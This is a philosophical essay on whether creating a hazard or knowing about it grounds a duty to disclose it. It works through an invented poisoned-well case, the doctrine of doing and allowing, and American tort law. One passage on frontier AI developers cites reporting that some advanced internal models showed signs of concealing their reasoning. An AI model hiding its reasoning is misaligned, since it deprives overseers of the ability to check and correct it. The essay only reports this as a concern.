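# Knowing about a hazard and creating it as grounds for a duty to disclose

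## Four positions towards a hazard

A hazard is a thing or state of affairs that can cause serious harm, even if it never does, such as a cracked dam. A duty to disclose a hazard is a moral or legal obligation to tell the people it could harm. People commonly have this duty because they created the hazard through their own conduct, with or without fault, or because they know about it. A fact that explains why someone has a duty is called the ground of that duty. One of these grounds can be present without the other, because people sometimes create hazards unknowingly and learn of hazards they did not create.

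An invented case shows the combinations. A town of three thousand people drinks from one well. Since spring, a tasteless, odorless industrial solvent has been seeping into the well from two workshops uphill. The more solvent people drink, the more of them will develop liver disease.

Abbott owns one of the workshops. Her storage tank split along a weld that had passed every inspection, so nobody could call her careless. Last week she found the split and worked out how much solvent had escaped and where it had gone. She has told no one. Burke owns the other workshop, where a pipe under the concrete floor has been leaking for just as long, but he does not know about it. Castro, a chemist from another city, took home a bottle of tap water after visiting her sister. She tested it at her laboratory out of curiosity and found solvent at many times the safe level, but she does not know where it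 comes from. Doyle runs the town's hardware shop and sells kits that would detect the solvent, but he has never thought to use one.

Abbott and Burke are creators of the hazard, but only Abbott knows about it. Castro and Doyle are bystanders, people who did not help to create the hazard but could do something about it. Castro knows about it, and Doyle does not.

Abbott's case is the easy one. Nearly everyone would say that she must tell the town tonight and drain the tank. She is not to blame for the leak, because the weld was bad, but that does not excuse a week of silence.

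Burke's case is harder. If the facts alone settle what a person ought to do, Burke already ought to warn the town and merely has a good excuse for not doing it. If duties depend on the evidence a person has, Burke does not yet have a duty to warn, because he has no evidence. People on both sides can agree about whether he is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* illustrates the usual starting point with a man who presses a button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on. He is to blame for her fall only if he knew, roughly, that pressing the button would make her fall, or if his ignorance was itself his fault. Many philosophers think even this requires too much awareness. As long as nothing has given Burke a reason to look under his floor, he seems blameless. But his ignorance seems a much weaker reason to excuse him from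 paying to clean the groundwater.

Castro seems to have a duty to phone the town. Metapsychology's review of *What We Owe to Each Other*, by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quotes him as holding that it is wrong to withhold, out of mere indifference, information that would save another person a great deal of time and effort in their life's project. This applies even if the other person is not desperate, provided that telling them involves no significant sacrifice. If we should share information to save a stranger time and effort, we should surely share it to protect them from poison. The principle may be just Scanlon's own moral intuition, as the reviewer complains, but it is widely shared. The case of the well fits more closely with another of his principles, that people should prevent something very bad when a slight or even moderate sacrifice would do it.

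In *Informed Bystanders’ Duty to Warn*, the legal scholar Gilat Bachar (2024) calls people in Castro's position "informed bystanders", meaning people or bodies with credible non-public information about harm that others face. Bachar finds that American courts tend to weigh four things, mostly without spelling them out, when they decide whether someone had a duty to warn: expertise, certainty, the burden of warning relative to the harm, and a position of power or some special capacity to act. Castro has expertise and a measurement, and she could give a warning by telephone, but she has no special position. Bachar calls such people "true" informed bystanders. She thinks that they may have a moral duty to warn, but that the law should not impose one because it would expose an ill-defined group of people to lawsuits. The common law's no-duty rule already leaves a stranger mostly free to keep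 silent. Her main example is a colleague who knows about a serial abuser, and she ties the moral duty to knowledge of repeated harm, partly because a pattern makes another victim more likely. Castro doesn't have to infer future harm from a pattern, because the town drinks from the well every day.

For now, Doyle seems to owe nothing in particular. A duty to test every well, roof and gas line he might conceivably test would take over his life. If three customers asked him in the same week why their dogs were sick, that would start to change.

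The stringency of a duty is how great a sacrifice, or how weighty a competing duty, it takes to override it. This is separate from whether the duty exists. If speaking up would bankrupt Abbott, most people would still tell her to speak. Suppose Castro used her employer's instrument without permission and would lose her job if this came out. Many people would admire her for calling, but fewer would insist that she had to.

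One explanation of this difference starts from the doctrine of doing and allowing, the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Warren Quinn's version, on which doing and allowing harm conflict with different rights, and the right against being harmed is much harder to override. Quinn cautions that a right that is easier to override does not matter less when someone violates it for no good reason. A householder's right to keep the police out is easier to override than the right to keep other citizens out, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. So if Castro says nothing because she cannot be bothered, it hardly helps her that she might have been excused had speaking up required a real sacrifice.

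The boundaries between the four positions are also less clear than they appear in the story. Doyle might, for example, have sold Burke the pipe. Bachar's classification allows for people like this, such as a data broker who supplied information that a stalker used to track his victim, and who bore some indirect responsibility for a risk that somebody else imposed. Bachar also describes "implicated" informed bystanders, whose earlier failure to act may have contributed to the danger, such as a former employer who let an abuser leave quietly. These bystanders are somewhere between Abbott and Castro, and Bachar thinks a legal duty to warn is appropriate for them.

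### What a duty may require

"Abbott must do something about the well" runs together at least six demands:

- **To find out.** Burke could have someone scan his floor for leaks. Castro might run a second sample before she alarms three thousand people.
- **To warn**, which means telling those at risk, or those who can protect them, that the hazard exists. "Don't drink the water" is a complete warning.
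- **To give evidence**, in a form that others can check and with the doubts left in: Castro's readings and the instrument's margin of error, or Abbott's tank records.
- **To stop** whatever is feeding the hazard. Abbott can drain the tank.
- **To repair**, here by pumping out and treating the groundwater.
- **To compensate** people for what they have lost, from medical bills to the price of bottled water.

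Disclosure means sharing what one knows about a hazard, including the evidence and the uncertainty. A warning is one form of disclosure, and the difference between a bare warning and full disclosure matters more for Abbott than for Castro. Abbott could ring the waterworks anonymously and say only that the water is unsafe. That would protect people tonight, but it would leave doctors guessing at the poison and engineers drilling in the wrong field, when she could have told them the chemical, the date and the quantity. Castro's readings are nearly all she has, so by sending them she discloses about as much as she can.

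Finding out more about a hazard can also conflict with warning people about it. Bachar points out that a warning differs from pulling someone out of a river, because the harm has not yet happened when the bystander speaks and because the warning can damage somebody's reputation. A false alarm about the well could ruin two workshops, so Castro has reason to check her result, but not to take a month over it while people drink the water every hour.

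Suppose Castro calls, sends her readings, and the town switches to bottled water. She may have to answer some questions, but she has otherwise done her duty. The tank is still leaking, the ground is still full of solvent, and some people are already ill, but she doesn't have to put any of this right. If the mayor sent her part of the clean-up bill because she had known about the leak, she could fairly refuse to pay. She could still refuse if she had traced the solvent to Abbott's tank. She would have had one more thing to report, but someone else would still owe the money. A bystander can therefore have a duty to warn people about a leak without having a duty to stop it, repair it or compensate anyone.

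If Castro were standing next to a valve that would shut off the leak, she ought to turn it. She would have that duty for the same reason she has a duty to call, which is that people are in danger and she can easily spare them. The duty shrinks as the burden on her grows, and nobody would expect her to spend her savings on a new tank for Abbott. If she keeps quiet for a month and more people fall ill, they might well say that she owes them something. If she does, she owes it for her own silence, whereas Abbott and Burke owe for the solvent.

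Burke's case also shows the separation. If the town has already learned everything from Castro and Abbott when an inspector finds the pipe under Burke's floor, he has little left to warn anyone about. He still seems to owe the other three things, although some people would make a blameless creator pay only a share of the losses.

### Knowledge as a ground and knowledge as a condition

Castro ought to call the waterworks because people are drinking poison and because she knows they are. There are good arguments against treating these as two reasons of the same kind.

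Väyrynen, in *Reasons Why in Normative Explanation*, considers the fact that a person is able to help. People ought to help others because, for instance, the others need it. That one can help is normally not among the reasons. If it were, every duty would have one reason in common, and there would be at least something to be said for each of the heinous acts that a person is able to commit. Ability does something else: it allows the need to be a reason for this person to act. Väyrynen compares the dryness of a match. Striking the match causes it to light, and being dry merely lets the striking do so. Philosophers who follow Jonathan Dancy call a fact of this kind an enabler, and "condition" is a plainer word for it. (There are exceptions. For someone recovering from paralysis, the fact that she can now flex her arm may itself be a reason to flex it.)

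Knowledge seems to belong on the same side as ability. In *The Priority of the Epistemic*, Scheall and Crutchfield argue that if the principle that "ought" implies "can" is to guide anyone, "can" has to mean "can deliberately". With luck, almost anything is possible. Burke might hang a "do not drink" sign on the well as a practical joke and save the whole town by luck. Scheall and Crutchfield conclude that being able to do something deliberately means knowing enough, or being able to learn enough, to do it without luck.

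This account fits Burke's case fairly well. His duty has had a ground since spring, because the solvent in the water is his, but he lacks a condition for acting on it until the inspector shows him the pipe. He then has to act immediately, although nothing has changed about who created the leak. The words "able to learn" also matter, because if a cheap test would have revealed the leak, Burke could have known about it, and his ignorance protects him less.

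The same account has an awkward result when applied to Castro. Her duty now rests on the town's need, but the town needs Doyle's help just as much. The obvious reason the duty falls on her is that she knows about the hazard and he does not, which makes her knowledge sound like a ground after all. A defender of Väyrynen's distinction can reply with the example of someone striking two matches, one dry and one wet. Dryness explains why only one of them lights, but the striking still lights it. That reply seems right. The town's need explains why anybody should warn it, and Castro's knowledge explains why she is in a position to do so. Calling knowledge a ground is therefore convenient shorthand for the longer fact that others are in danger and this agent knows it and can tell them.

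Knowledge may also change how much a duty demands. Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, discusses Dancy's example of a woman in trouble. Her need for help is a reason for me to help her. My being the only other person around is not a reason by itself, but it strengthens the one her need gives. Similarly, if Castro alone knows about the solvent, more depends on her call than if the state laboratory had published the same reading that morning. Vorobej thinks that Dancy draws more distinctions than he needs, and that facts which enable a reason work in much the same way as facts which strengthen one. On his view, neither kind counts for anything alone, and both add to the support that another fact provides. Even if he is right, both kinds still differ from the reason they support.

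Creating a hazard, unlike knowing about it, can determine who has to clean it up. Suppose ten firms, one of them Abbott's, all know about the solvent and could clean the ground at the same price. The town's need is the same whichever firm does the work. Abbott still has to do it, and only the fact that she caused the leak explains why.

### The question about frontier developers

Frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, seem to stand where Abbott stands. They build the systems and see them before anyone else does. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) described industry leaders warning in September that their own systems could endanger humanity, and raised the question of what they had to gain by saying so. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited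 more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. According to Business Standard's summary of that reporting, *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning. This is second-hand testimony, and outsiders have little means of checking it. Independent experts, who can assess a hazard and neither created it nor work for its creator, seem to stand where Castro stands, except that they often lack the access to AI systems that a water sample gives Castro. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) warned that the companies' internal and often private development of AI is itself a serious threat to society. If developers are both the creators and the best-informed parties, do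 they owe only what any creator owes, or do they have a compounded duty, one that is stronger or wider because more than one ground supports it? And do developers and experts really fit the positions they seem to occupy?

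## Failing to warn of a danger one has created

Suppose that Abbott and Castro both keep quiet about the solvent, Abbott because she fears for her workshop and Castro because she fears for her job. Each knows that people are drinking it and could stop them with a telephone call. Most people would think worse of Abbott. The doctrine of doing and allowing seems to explain this, since Abbott's tank poisoned the well when it split in the spring, and Castro did nothing to the well. But this week both are only failing to warn people, so a defender of the doctrine has to explain how something Abbott did in the past makes her present silence worse.

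### Why a bystander's silence counts as allowing harm

The case for the doctrine usually starts from pairs of examples. In *If This Is My Body*, Fiona Woollard (2013) describes Bob, who will die of a snake bite unless he gets to a hospital at once. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could block it with his car, but then he would reach the hospital too late, so he drives on and Victor dies. In the other version, the boulder is sitting in the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush Victor. The same two lives are at stake in both versions, yet most people think Bob may drive on in the first but may not push the boulder in the second.

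Warren Quinn's explanation, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people's bodies would not be their own without a special protection against being harmed. If others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, what happened to his body would depend on the balance of gains and losses, and his own wishes would have no authority. He has a real say only if he can refuse even when others need his body more than he does. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this argument would support almost any set of strong rights, such as strong rights over the upper half of one's body and weak ones over the lower half.

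Woollard tries to fill this gap with the idea of imposition, in which one person's conduct or needs intrude on what belongs to another. Pushing the boulder imposes on Victor, but a strict rule that Bob must stop it would impose on Bob, because it would put his car and his life at Victor's disposal. Woollard argues that for people's bodies to belong to them, they need both protection from others who would harm them and permission to let some harm happen.

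She distinguishes doing harm from merely allowing it by looking at the sequence of events that led to the harm. An agent does harm if some fact about the agent's behavior is part of that sequence, and merely allows harm if the behavior is only a background condition. For example, the boulder's rolling downhill is part of the sequence that kills Victor, while the absence of a wall in its path is a background condition, as facts about what did not happen normally are.

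In the town, the sequence runs from the two leaks through the soil to the well, and then to people's kitchens. Castro's failure to call is more like the missing wall. It is not a step in that sequence, so she allows the harm but does not do it.

She can still be responsible for it. If she had called, people would have stopped drinking, and on a common view of causation that makes her silence one of the causes of their illness. Jonathan Bennett, a critic of the doctrine, thought that only muddled thinking could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem like "I had nothing to do with it".

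Some silences also come closer to doing harm. Philippa Foot's example is an actor who spoils a performance by staying at home. On Woollard's view, as Charlotte Unruh summarizes it in *Letting Climate Change* (2021), a fact can be part of the harmful sequence if it goes against what people normally presuppose. Nobody in the town presupposes anything about Castro, who was only visiting her sister. If she were the town's official water tester, and people drank every morning because she had raised no alarm, it would be much harder to call her silence a background condition.

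### The poisoned teapot

Jason Hanna examined people in Abbott's position in *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his case, an agent put a lethal dose of poison into a teapot this morning. The man who drinks from it at the same time every afternoon will die unless she warns him now. If she says nothing, she will have failed to stop her earlier act from becoming a killing, though her silence will not itself be the killing. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm.

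Suppose that she also finds five people drowning, whom she did not endanger, and has time either to save them or to warn the tea-drinker. If she had simply come across all six in danger, she ought to save the five. But she poisoned the tea, and Hanna thinks that intuitively she must warn the tea-drinker. Her silence would therefore be worse than merely allowing harm.

Suppose five people are about to drink from the pot, and she can reach them in time only by driving along a narrow mountain road and running over an innocent stranger who is lying there unconscious. Someone who must kill either one person or five should kill the one. So if letting the five die of her poison were as bad as killing them now, she ought to drive on. It seems clear that she may not do so, which makes her silence less bad than doing harm.

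These verdicts imply, roughly, that an agent's own victim counts for more than five strangers she could save, and that a person she would have to kill now counts for more than five of her own victims. Unruh mostly tells the story with two people instead of five, which makes it easier to agree that the agent should leave the drowning strangers. If five hundred people were in the water, nearly everyone would surely want her to save them, so her own victim's special claim is strong but limited.

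In Abbott's case, the extra weight affects how much she must be willing to sacrifice, since she will probably never have to choose between telephoning the town and saving drowning strangers. Woollard, reviewing *From Morality to the End of Reason*, a 2013 book by Ingmar Persson, writes that people must make greater sacrifices to save someone whom their own past behavior has put in danger. That would explain why a hardship that might excuse Castro does not excuse Abbott. But it would still be wrong for her to burn down the waterworks with the night watchman inside, even if that were the only way to stop the pump.

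### Persson's charge of self-indulgence

A defender of the doctrine who accepts both of Hanna's verdicts has to defend two ideas. One is what Persson calls the "self-other divide", on which a person's own agency matters to her in a way that other people's does not. That is why the agent leaves the drowning strangers. The other is a "present-self focus", which gives what a person does now priority over what she did before, so she does not run over the man on the road. Persson thinks neither can be justified.

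*Två handling/underlåtelseparadoxer* (Persson, 2002), a Swedish paper on two paradoxes about acts and omissions, gives an example in which you innocently give a man called Vic a light nudge while squeezing past him on a narrow cliff ledge. He loses his balance and will fall to his death unless you help him. You then notice that his falling body would stop a landslide that is about to kill five people. Persson argues that anyone who thinks it wrong to push Vic off the ledge to save the five must also think it wrong to let him fall. But if somebody else had nudged him, the doctrine would let you leave him and save the five. Persson asks how anyone can in good conscience let five people die because the nudge happened to be her own. In the later book he finds "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence" in this.

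An obvious reply is that the past often makes this kind of difference. If you had promised to catch Vic, you would have to do so, and nobody would call you self-indulgent. Persson agrees that past facts can matter, but he thinks promises are different. If you never made the promise, nobody breaks one when Vic falls, whereas a killing takes place whoever nudged him.

Woollard defends both ideas. What a person does now reflects her present decision, while she cannot change her past acts and can only limit their effects, so it makes sense that her reasons against killing now are the strongest. Her past acts still matter because the permission to allow harm is meant to protect people from having to put their bodies and belongings at others' service. Someone who has to deal with a threat that she herself poses has much less reason to complain that others are using her. This seems to me a good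 answer in Abbott's case, since she can hardly complain that the town is using her when it asks what came out of her tank.

Any such defense can easily prove too much. According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Hanna argues that the promising ways of showing that letting oneself do harm is worse than allowing it also seem to make it as bad as doing it, and the reverse. Unruh tries to avoid this by arguing as follows:

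1. An agent who fails to warn her victim is failing to prevent a harm, so what she does now is a kind of allowing.
2. It is an unusual kind, because she also contributed to the harm through an earlier act, and her silence settles whether that act turns into a killing.
3. People are responsible for their own acts in a way that they are not responsible for anyone else's. Without a sense of this, they could hardly see themselves as separate agents who deliberate, decide and deal with others.
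4. A person's own agency therefore carries special moral weight, and it is harder to justify leaving a harmful process to run if she started it.

Unruh admits that this does not show why a person's own agency should count for so much. Wanting to keep one's hands clean would be a poor reason to let strangers drown. So she adds an argument that Hanna had considered and rejected. The agent who puts poison in the pot wrongs the drinker at once by exposing him to a risk. People who wrong others acquire special obligations to prevent, reduce or make up for the resulting harm. These obligations are strong enough to put her victim ahead of strangers, but nobody thinks they allow her to kill an innocent person to meet them.

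This largely answers Persson, because the agent is no longer concerned with her own record. She has put a particular man in danger and owes him a warning. If she saved five strangers instead, she would have done a great deal of good, but she would not have given him the warning she owed him.

Hanna rejected the argument using the case of a person whose medical condition will make her sleepwalk violently. This person could buy an expensive drug to prevent this, or give the money away and prevent much more harm. It seems she should buy the drug, even though she hasn't wronged anyone yet. Unruh replied that people also have obligations to those they can foresee wronging. Someone who tends to drive home drunk should order a taxi before going out, even if the fare would save a life elsewhere.

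In a harder case of Hanna's, an agent started something last week that was going to kill five people. Five minutes ago she pressed a button that will save them but kill someone else, and a second button would now undo both effects. Hanna expects defenders of the doctrine to say that the agent must press the second button, because she was wrong to start a new threat. Unruh points out that the five are now safe and that pressing it would put them back in danger. The doctrine does not settle whether she must press it. Someone who creates a hazard could face the same problem whenever the remedy is also dangerous, for example if Abbott had treated the groundwater with a chemical that threatened one family's garden well.

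Unruh also thinks that letting oneself do harm is much more common than the teapot example suggests, because many harms take years to arrive. Her main example is climate change. A government that paid for coal-fired power stations, and fifty years later passes up a chance to prevent the damage, lets itself do harm even if all its members have changed. She requires only that the agent's behavior could make a difference to the outcome and that the agent is identifiably the same throughout, and she thinks companies can qualify. A city council that bought cheap, faulty railway switches years ago and now declines to replace them lets itself do harm, while a pressure group that could have pushed the council to act merely allows the harm. So if Abbott's workshop were a company, it would still have a duty to warn after replacing its managers.

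### Careless, innocent and uncertain creators

Hanna's agent poisoned the tea, whereas Abbott was not at fault for her leak. Unruh thinks that the agent should save her own victim before the strangers, but may not run anyone over to do it. On Unruh's view, this holds whether the agent meant to kill, was careless, or hid the poison in the pot because nowhere else was safe from another poisoner.

The negligent case is fairly easy for Unruh's argument, because a careless person also wrongs those she puts at risk. The innocent case is harder. Unruh imagines that the agent took the arsenic from a jar that one of the victims had mislabeled as sugar. Unruh thinks that once the agent finds out, she should still drive back to the tea-drinkers rather than help the strangers. But Unruh bases special obligations on having wronged someone, and it is odd to say that the agent wronged people by offering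 them what everyone had reason to think was sugar.

Unruh could concede that someone who blamelessly creates a danger has weaker obligations, but she thinks this conflicts with our intuitions. She instead appeals to Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child despite taking every precaution. He is not to blame, yet people expect him to feel and act differently from a passer-by. Unruh argues that the innocent poisoner should likewise take responsibility for what she did and so acquire obligations to the victims.

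That is plausible, but it again relies mostly on the claim that a person's own agency matters. Woollard's argument handles the innocent case better, because the arsenic came from the agent whether or not she was at fault, so she still has less claim to stand aside. Persson's ledge case supports the same verdict. He says there was nothing wrong with the nudge itself, and that it becomes wrong only in combination with the failure to lend a hand. I am less confident when the agent could save more people elsewhere. If the man about to drink from the pot mislabeled the jar himself, and five strangers are drowning, it is no longer obvious that he comes first. But Abbott only has to make a telephone call, and in her case innocence hardly seems to matter.

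There may also be a limit to how innocently someone can create a danger and still have a special duty to warn of it. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have argued that the doctrine leads to paralysis, because almost anything a person does will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future. According to the encyclopedia, Unruh later replied that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the behavior raises someone's risk in advance. Storing tons of solvent uphill from a well raises that risk even if the tank has good welds, but it is less clear whether spooning what looks like sugar into a teapot does.

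The harm may also be only probable. In another of Unruh's variants, the agent does not know whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. She can either hurry back and pour it away or save five strangers who she knows have swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks she may go back, and perhaps must, whether she is 95, 85 or only 75 percent sure that she used poison.

How hard this is to accept depends on how many people will drink. If there are five, a 75 percent chance of poison means 3.75 expected deaths against five certain ones, so a little special concern for one's own victims is enough to justify protecting them instead. With one drinker, the agent would be letting five people die to remove a 75 percent chance of killing one. That is hard to accept, and I doubt anyone would accept it if the chance were 10 percent.

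A warning is different because it takes little effort and the agent can say that she is unsure. She could shout "Don't drink that, I may have used the wrong jar" on her way to the strangers. A chance of harm too small to justify abandoning a rescue can still be large enough to require a warning. If Abbott thought it only 10 percent likely that her solvent had reached the well, she ought to tell the town that.

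### Hiding evidence and silencing other people

So far Abbott has only kept quiet. Suppose Castro writes to the waterworks, and Abbott takes the letter from its mailbox and burns it. She has now done more than fail to speak, because she has removed something that would have protected people. Philosophers have discussed acts like this at length, usually with examples about safety nets.

In one of Jeff McMahan's cases, a person jumps from a burning building. A firefighter sets up a self-standing net and leaves to do other work, and then the jumper's enemy pulls the net away. The enemy seems to have killed the jumper, although he only removed a barrier. In another case, an accountant misunderstands his client and is about to sign away 10 percent of her income to save people in a poor village, and she telephones to stop him. She also removes a barrier, but she seems merely to allow the villagers'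 deaths.

McMahan thinks that removing a barrier to harm counts as merely allowing harm only if the agent provided the barrier and it either needs her continued support or has not yet begun to work. Woollard thinks it depends on whom the barrier belongs to. Suppose that interest from the client's bank account has been feeding the village for over a year without any effort from her. On Woollard's view, she still merely allows harm if she takes the money out, because it is hers, but she would be doing harm if it belonged to the villagers.

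On McMahan's view, Abbott does harm by burning the letter, because the warning came from someone else. Woollard's view gives the same result if the letter already belongs to the town once it is in the waterworks' mailbox. Woollard's view is harder to apply if Abbott frightens Castro out of writing, because a warning that Castro has not yet given still belongs to Castro.

Other philosophers put such acts in a category between doing and allowing harm. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is normally no worse than allowing harm, but is worse when what the victims need does not belong to the agent, as Castro's letter does not belong to Abbott. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling harm, a term that can also cover supplying what another person needs to cause harm. On their view, people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid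 allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. Experiments by Barry, Øverland and Matthew Lindauer suggest that ordinary people also treat removing a barrier as distinct from doing or allowing harm.

Samuel Rickless is the exception. He counts all genuine removals of barriers as merely allowing harm, and he thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgment about the net. If a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people, he argues, it would no longer look like a killing. He may be right about the passer-by, but people rarely burn a warning to save someone else. Abbott has no such excuse, and burning the letter is unjustified even if it only allows harm.

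Destroying one's own evidence is closer to silence. If Castro deletes her readings before anyone has seen them, she withdraws help that was hers to give, and on Woollard's account she merely allows harm. When Abbott shreds her tank records, she is already letting herself do harm, and she also makes it harder for doctors and engineers to limit the damage later. Timothy Hall thinks the morality of such "denials of resources" depends largely on who has a right to the resource, and that these rights do not come simply from the personal rights people have before any political arrangements exist. If a town law gave residents a right to safety records, Abbott would be depriving them of something that was theirs when she shredded the records.

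Lying is worse still. Suppose the town grows suspicious and is about to switch to bottled water, and Abbott says she has tested the well and found it clean. Foot distinguished removing a barrier to harm, which she counted as allowing harm, from keeping a harmful sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped, which she counted as doing harm. Woollard objects that Foot does not explain how to tell these apart, but Abbott's lie looks like a clear case of keeping the harm going. The residents do choose to drink the water, and Woollard notes that we usually do not say an agent did harm if the sequence ran wholly through someone else's independent will. But the residents' choices are not independent of Abbott's, because they are relying on what she told them.

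None of this depends on having created the hazard. If Doyle burned Castro's letter to keep a panic from hurting trade, he would no longer be a mere bystander, even though he spilled no solvent.

### Critics of the distinction

If doing harm is no worse than allowing it, the explanation of why Abbott's silence is worse than Castro's is in doubt. James Rachels used two cases to argue that doing harm is no worse. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Smith's behavior seems no worse than Jones's, and Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

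I think the best reply is Quinn's, that the doctrine is about how much it takes to justify an act. Neither man has any justification, so comparing them cannot show that killing and letting die need equally good justifications. Frances Kamm adds a test of what each man has made himself liable to. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would somehow bring the boy back to life. Even Shelly Kagan, who rejects the doctrine, denies that moral factors simply add up in the way Rachels's inference requires.

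Kagan's own objection is that nobody can draw the line between doing and allowing harm in a way that both fits our intuitions and matters morally. On one test, a person does harm if the harm would not have happened without her. This wrongly counts a king as doing harm when he refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance. The king merely lets his brother starve, but if the king had never existed, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat. On another test, a person does harm if the harm would not have happened had she reacted differently, but then everyone who watches a person drown does harm. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* adds awkward cases, including people who weigh in on grant applications that would have gone through without them.

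Bennett distinguished doing harm from allowing it, but in a way that makes the difference look trivial. Roughly, a person does harm if most of the ways she could have behaved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most of them would not. He thought killing usually seems worse only because it is usually easier to avoid. If so, Abbott's silence is no worse than Castro's, since either could end it with the same telephone call. In *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, Woollard replies that even Bennett's distinction matters indirectly, because people cannot be expected to think about every harm they might prevent.

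Her account of harmful sequences is a more direct reply to Kagan. On this account, the starving brother dies because he has no food, and the king's refusal is only a background condition. A drawback is that removing a barrier may or may not count as doing harm, depending on whose barrier it was, so people have to settle questions about rights before they can say whether someone did harm or allowed it. Fiery Cushman and his colleagues found in experiments that moral judgments affect whether people classify behavior as doing or allowing. A critic could say that the distinction reflects moral views people already hold and cannot be used to justify them.

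Abbott would still have to call the town if we rejected the doctrine. Haji explains in a review of *From Morality to the End of Reason* that Persson wants to replace it with a morality in which reasons to help can be as strong as reasons not to harm, and which therefore requires more of everyone. Under that morality, Castro could no longer excuse herself as only a bystander, and she might have to call even if she would lose her job for it.

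The title of Carlsmith's essay suggests another way to question the distinction, from the victim's side. A woman with liver disease is equally ill whether someone poisoned her or merely failed to warn her, and given the choice, she would presumably take whatever gave her the best chance of staying well. It can seem strange for a moral rule to protect people in a way they would not choose for themselves.

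Quinn and Woollard can answer that she has an interest not only in surviving but also in her body's being hers, so that others may not use it up whenever that would do more good overall. In Kamm's version, someone whom others let die loses only the life he would have had with their help, whereas someone who is killed loses the life he had without it. In the town, the woman could fairly say to Castro, "You could have helped me." To Abbott she could say, "It was your solvent, and you let me go on drinking it." This answer is less comforting to the five people in the water, who die because the agent went to warn someone else and would have lived if a stranger, rather than the agent, had poisoned the tea.

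## How the law separates creators from bystanders

Suppose several people in the town develop liver disease and sue Abbott and Castro for keeping quiet. In most American states, the case against Castro would fail before a jury heard what she knew. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. A judge normally decides first whether there was any duty. Castro is a stranger to the town, and under the common law's no-duty rule a stranger need not help or warn someone in danger.

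A bystander generally has no legal duty to rescue someone, even when rescue would be easy. Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, repeat the treatise writer William Prosser's example of an expert swimmer who has a boat and a rope but sits on the dock smoking while a man drowns in front of him. The swimmer has broken no legal duty. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court found that a man who saw a co-worker drowning had no duty to rescue him.

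Courts traditionally explained the rule by contrasting misfeasance, which is active misconduct that injures others, with nonfeasance, which is a failure to help or protect them. If a pedestrian steps in front of a car, the driver must take reasonable care to avoid hitting him, but a bystander who sees this has no legal duty even to shout. The legal rule resembles the doctrine of doing and allowing but is more drastic. Castro is morally required to call the town unless calling would be a great burden to her, yet the law doesn't require her to call even if it would be no burden at all.

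*A Pluralistic Analysis of the Therapist/Physician Duty to Warn Third Parties* (Cardi, 2009) gives the two most common justifications for the rule, that forcing people to act charitably would take away too much of their liberty and that courts would not know where to stop. A court that required us to lift a baby off the railroad tracks would have to explain why we may still refuse our spare change to the homeless. Both arguments are weaker against a duty merely to warn. A telephone call takes very little of Castro's liberty, and a court could require warnings of serious physical danger without requiring gifts to the poor. According to Bachar, most scholars of philosophy, politics and law think there should be at least a limited legal duty of easy rescue. The legal scholar Steven Heyman describes a historical defense of the rule, that Anglo-American law has grown so closely around it that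 changing it would transform the rest. He does not think history alone is a reason to keep the rule.

Courts have made several exceptions. Innkeepers must take care of their guests, and schools must take care of their students, because of the relationship between them. Someone who undertakes a service must perform it carefully if others rely on it, so Castro would owe a duty if she had promised to test the well every month and the town had stopped testing it. Another exception, which applies to Abbott, covers people whose own earlier conduct created the danger.

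### Blameless conduct and continuing risk

The best-known modern version of that exception is section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, from 2012. Restatements are summaries of the common law written by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, and courts need not follow them. Under section 39, a person whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm, of a type characteristic of that conduct, must use reasonable care to prevent or minimize the harm. The duty exists even if the earlier conduct was "not tortious", meaning not a legal wrong at the time.

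Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed research on this continuing-risk rule for Jotwell in 2025, gives the example of a doctor who implanted a Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before its dangers came to light. The rule requires him to warn his patient once he learns of the dangers, even though he did nothing wrong when he implanted the device. Without the rule, he could presumably say nothing and face no liability. A driver whose car stalls in the road also has to take reasonable steps to protect oncoming traffic, even if the breakdown was not his fault.

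An example adapted from the first Restatement (1934) is closer to Abbott's case. On Friday Mel lends his car to a neighbor, reasonably believing that it is in good repair. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish. Mel doesn't tell the neighbor, and on Saturday the brakes fail and the neighbor is hurt. Mel was not at fault when he lent the car, so he is liable only because he kept quiet afterwards.

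*Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties* (Schwartz and Appel, 2011) quotes the drafters' reason for section 39, which is that the person created the risk. Both writers are defense lawyers who attacked other parts of the same chapter for expanding liability, but they treated section 39 as familiar law. The rule also fits Woollard and Unruh's view that someone who innocently poisons the tea still has a special duty to the people about to drink it.

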